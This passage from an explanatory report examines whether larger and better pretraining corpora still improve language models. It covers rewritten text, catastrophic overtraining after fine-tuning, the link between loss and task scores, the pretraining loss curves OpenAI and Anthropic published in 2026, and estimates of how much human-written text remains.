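
Purely rewritten text starts with an advantage but has the lowest exponent, so each doubling of the data helps less, and web text nearly catches up by 10 trillion tokens. The mixtures have slightly higher exponents than web text alone, but with two thirds rewritten, the higher floor eventually offsets the gain. For a very large model at 10 trillion tokens, the data term and floor add up to 1.70 for both that mixture and web text alone, and to 1.59 for the mixture with one third rewritten. Differences this small in the constants may not be real, but the advantage of mixing agrees with other evidence.

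Kim and colleagues trained a model on 200 million real tokens, had it generate more text, and trained a new model of the same size on both. The new model clearly outperformed the first. Earlier studies had found that models can deteriorate when trained on model output, and Kim and colleagues credit the real text with preventing this. The generated text contained no facts from outside the original corpus, so the gain must have come from using the same information better. When a model trained on a much larger corpus rewrites text, it can also bring in outside knowledge, so this kind of rewriting partly adds new data.

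### When more pretraining makes fine-tuning harder

Training on more text can also make a model perform worse after fine-tuning. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned training snapshots of OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, to follow instructions. The base model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens, but after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion-token version scored up to 3% lower on instruction following and about 2% lower on science questions than the 2.3-trillion-token version.

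Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining, and explain it by growing sensitivity. Fine-tuning moves a model's parameters and so damages some of what pretraining taught it. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, give an approximation for the damage:

increase in pretraining loss ≈ ½ × (distance moved)² × sharpness

Sharpness measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the model's parameters in the direction of the change fine-tuning makes. For example, if fine-tuning originally added 0.05 to the loss, and further pretraining lowers the loss by 0.02 but doubles the sharpness, fine-tuning now adds 0.10, and the fine-tuned model's loss ends up 0.03 higher.

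The snapshots came from one long run in which the learning rate (the size of each update) was falling, so they differed in learning rate as well as in amount of text. Springer and colleagues therefore trained separate small models on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens, lowering the learning rate to zero in every run. Longer pretraining still made the models more sensitive to fine-tuning and to random noise in their parameters.

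Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute more of the harm to that final reduction in the learning rate. In SmolLM, a 3-billion-parameter model whose developers kept the rate constant for most of the run, sharpness stayed flat until the rate began to fall, then rose steeply. Forgetting after fine-tuning rose at the same point. Rofin and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational.

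In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by never lowering the learning rate. Their 8-billion-parameter model had a pretraining loss 0.127 higher than the best conventional one, but scored 1.1 points higher after fine-tuning. The gain for a 1-billion-parameter model was only 0.3 points. The advantage also held in runs with 2 trillion tokens.

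Watts and colleagues, who include two of Springer's co-authors, tested a training method that looks for parameters where small changes do little harm. In a 60-million-parameter model trained on 192 billion tokens, fine-tuning on code raised the pretraining loss by about 0.1, compared with 0.5 for the standard method. The benefit grew with the amount of pretraining text. The method roughly doubles the compute needed for training, but using it only in a late stage of OLMo-2-1B's training still reduced forgetting by 31% after fine-tuning on mathematics. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that stronger weight decay during pretraining also improves results after fine-tuning.

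A developer who sees this decline can therefore change the training method before cutting the corpus. The decline may also be limited to small models trained on extreme amounts of text. At 3 trillion tokens, OLMo-1B had been trained on about 3,000 tokens per parameter. Springer and colleagues found no decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the same number of tokens, or about 430 per parameter.

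## Whether larger corpora still pay in the strongest models

Nearly all the controlled experiments on training data used models far smaller than the ones companies now sell. There is less evidence about the largest models, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published the pretraining losses of their main models. These losses show that pretraining is still making models better at predicting text, but it is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from larger corpora.

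### How loss relates to task scores

On a task with many steps, a small fall in loss can bring a large rise in the score. Suppose a solution needs 20 correct steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time solves 36% of such tasks (0.95²⁰). At 99% per step, it solves 82%. If each step is one token with only one acceptable value, then

success rate = e^(−n × L)

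where n is the number of steps and L is the average loss on them in nats. Going from 95% to 99% lowers L from 0.051 to 0.010, a change that would barely show in the average loss over a whole corpus.

The formula also gives the length of task that a model completes half the time, which is about 0.69/L steps, or about 13 steps at 95% accuracy per step and 69 at 99%. Halving L doubles this length, so returns that diminish when measured by loss can look constant, or even grow, when measured by the length of task a model can finish. Real tasks fit the formula less well, because a model can notice and repair some of its mistakes, and one misunderstanding can cause several.

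Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo used similar calculations in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) to question reports that abilities appear suddenly as models grow. GPT-3's arithmetic scores jumped at a certain model size when they graded answers as right or wrong, but rose smoothly when they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers.

This shows that a scoring method can create a jump, but some jumps have other causes. In the experiments on nested sentences, individual training runs finished with scores near 0% or 100%, even though the test didn't require a long chain of correct steps. All-or-nothing scoring can also be appropriate, since a program that almost works may be useless to the person who asked for it.

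Forecasting a task score from loss is harder than forecasting the loss itself. Lourie, Hu and Cho examined 46 tasks in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) and found that only 39% followed a simple, predictable trend.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, got steadier results by estimating how high scores can go after post-training for a given amount of pretraining compute. They fitted an S-shaped curve to thousands of open models, meant to lie above 98% of the scores, then checked it against models from the following three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, the attainable score at a given amount of compute kept rising.

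This test is easy to pass, because even a flat line that ignored compute missed by only 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the curve. The results for models without post-training are more useful. These models were already close to the curve on a test of knowledge, but far below it on mathematics and on following instructions. Pretraining seems to determine most of the knowledge score, while post-training seems to add a lot to the other two. Compute combines model size with the number of training tokens, so none of these results isolates the effect of data.

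### The reported slowdown

In November 2024, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. The Information reported that OpenAI's next model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. OpenAI released that model as GPT-4.5 in February 2025.

According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing. Josh You of the research group Epoch AI believes OpenAI itself thought the model was worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, released that summer, used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Every earlier GPT release had used far more than the one before.

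Transformer gives two reasons for this retreat other than a failure of pretraining. One is a shortage of chips. By You's estimate, OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025, and continuing the old trend would have occupied at least 200,000 of them, probably for months. The other is that training models to reason had become a much cheaper way to get similar gains. The next dollar therefore bought more elsewhere than in pretraining, which is diminishing returns in the economist's sense, but pretraining could still have been working as well as the power law predicted.

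xAI's Grok 4 is a more direct example of a large corpus bringing little visible benefit. It had trained on more data than any earlier model, Transformer reports, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI had fallen behind on training methods, so this one case cannot show that the extra text was useless.

### The loss curves of 2026

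On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). He proposed that developers use such losses to compare models and set shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study at OpenAI and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied twelve days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's losses but argued that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

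The table gives some of the values reported in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The capability score is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The two companies' losses are not comparable.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
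| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |

GPT-4.5 looks better here than its reception suggested. It predicted text better than GPT-4o and scored 10 points higher. However, o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same loss, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 disappointed mostly by comparison with what reasoning models soon achieved. Determining whether it did worse than the power law predicted would require OpenAI's own forecast of its loss.

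Pretraining at OpenAI made little progress for a time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that GPT-5.2 had about the same loss as GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, estimate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and 0.156 a year after that. From GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra, the geometric mean of the probability given to the correct token rose from 40% to 47%. An unreleased OpenAI model had reached a loss of 0.732 by November.

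Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes these figures as confirmation that pretraining never reached a limit. They do rule out a permanent limit. The long flat stretch seems to reflect OpenAI's choices and difficulties more than a limit of the method. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months. On this account, the sudden fall was mostly OpenAI catching up.

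The fall may also be partly due to how OpenAI measured it. The test text is a small sample of the company's own code, and newer models train on more code than older ones did. The emphasis on code may not matter much, though, since Ivanov found in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open models' losses on code, web text and other recent material correlated strongly. Mowshowitz also raises the concern that the figures may not account for a change of tokenizer after GPT-4, but that change came long before the 2026 drop and cannot explain it.

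More text of the same kind is unlikely to account for the 0.14-nat fall from GPT-4o to GPT-6.2 Astra. With the constants fitted to Hoffmann and colleagues' runs, the data term at 10 trillion tokens is between 0.04 and 0.09 nats, which is the most that even unlimited text could have removed. This comparison is rough, because the constants come from web text and much older models, but it suggests that OpenAI changed more than the size of its corpus.

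### Gains outside pretraining

Ivanov estimated how much open models improve each year at a fixed pretraining loss, using 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. A formula using only pretraining loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in their capability scores. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the yearly gain of 13.3 points among the best open models.

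The other half of the progress accompanied lower pretraining loss. The margin of error is wide, with the share of progress at fixed loss anywhere from 35% to 75%. The release date is also a proxy for everything that changed over those 18 months. Epoch AI lists several changes that arrived together when capabilities began to grow faster: heavier use of reinforcement learning, models that write out their reasoning, and more computing power when answering.

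None of these lowers the published losses, because developers measure loss before post-training. But capabilities do not improve in step with loss. 机器之心 reports that improvement in OpenAI's capability scores did not speed up nearly as much in 2026 as improvement in its losses.

### Better text or more text?

Kaplan credits most of the recent growth in model capabilities to algorithmic progress, according to 机器之心. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A reply in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) points out that "most" still allows the largest models to have used more.

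It is hard to infer the size of a corpus from a limit on training operations, because the number of tokens also depends on how many parameters the model uses per token. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so 10²⁶ operations would cover about 17 trillion tokens for a model that uses 1 trillion parameters per token, or 170 trillion for one that uses 100 billion.

"Algorithmic progress" may also include better data, depending on how a company measures it. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) describes a likely method. The company estimates how much compute last year's methods would have needed to match this year's model, then divides that by the compute this year's model actually used. If the old methods would have needed 10²⁶ operations and the new model took 3 × 10²⁵, the gain is about threefold. Unless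 the company uses the same corpus for both, cleaner or better-chosen text counts as an algorithmic gain.

Better corpora could contribute a lot. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using combinations of public training recipes and public corpora, one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They compared the models on fairly easy benchmarks, because measuring loss on one fixed text would have favoured models trained on similar text. The newer corpora reduced the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and the newer recipes by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they reduced compute by a factor of about 44.

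Most of that gain from data must have come from better text rather than more of it. The largest budget was 10¹⁹ operations, enough to train on about 6 billion tokens at 20 tokens per parameter. The 2019 corpus already contained about 9 billion. The later corpora were much larger, but models this small could have been trained on only a fraction of them.

The split may differ in large models. Patel and Han suggest that a small model has little capacity to waste on poor text, while a large one can absorb almost anything. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a developer with a lot of compute has to repeat it more often. Some improvements to model design matter mainly because they make very large training runs possible, and an experiment with small models does not measure that benefit.

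*>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026), from the coding company Magic, reports that a new training recipe matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about one fiftieth of the compute. As compute rose in roughly tenfold steps from 10²¹ to 10²⁴ operations, the loss of Magic's own models on private code fell from 0.246 bits per byte to 0.222, 0.202 and 0.194. The new recipe lowered the loss at every level of compute, but each tenfold increase still reduced it by less than the one before.

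### How much text is left

The best-known estimate of the supply comes from Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI. In the 2024 version of *Will we run out of data?*, they put the stock of usable public text written by people at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. This figure accounts for text quality and for several passes over the same text. If corpora kept growing at the same rate, developers would use all of it between 2026 and 2032.

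The 2022 version of the forecast predicted that high-quality text would run out before 2026. It was later revised, partly because filtered web pages proved to be better training material than assumed, and partly because repeating some of the data did little harm. Such forecasts depend on what developers count as usable, which keeps changing.

The largest corpora with published sizes are well below 300 trillion tokens. Meta trained Llama 3 on over 15 trillion in 2024, and Alibaba trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion in 2025. The leading closed developers do not publish their corpus sizes. Patel and Han write of hundreds of trillions of tokens for the largest models. If that is right, some companies may already be close to the limit.

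Going from 36 trillion tokens to 300 trillion, about eight times as much text, would lower the loss by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats, based on the formula with the constants for Hoffmann and colleagues' runs. This estimate extrapolates far beyond those runs, and larger models would probably gain more than it predicts. Average loss also understates what a model could learn from the extra text. In the toy model of the long tail, eight times as much text lets a model learn four times as many facts, if it has the capacity to store them.

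Many developers extend the supply of text by repeating it or generating more. Patel and Han see this as an open risk. If synthetic text turns out to add little, the main source of the gains they measured will run out, because better selection can improve results only so far when the stock of text is fixed.

Outsiders cannot tell how much the strongest models still gain from additional text. Kaplan notes that developers rarely share even their pretraining losses, and the charts that OpenAI and Anthropic released plot loss against time. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute, but that would still mix the effects of model size and data. Only a data learning curve would separate them. Without one, nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the fall in loss from 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.237 for Fable 5.2 came from more text, better text, a larger model or better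 training methods.
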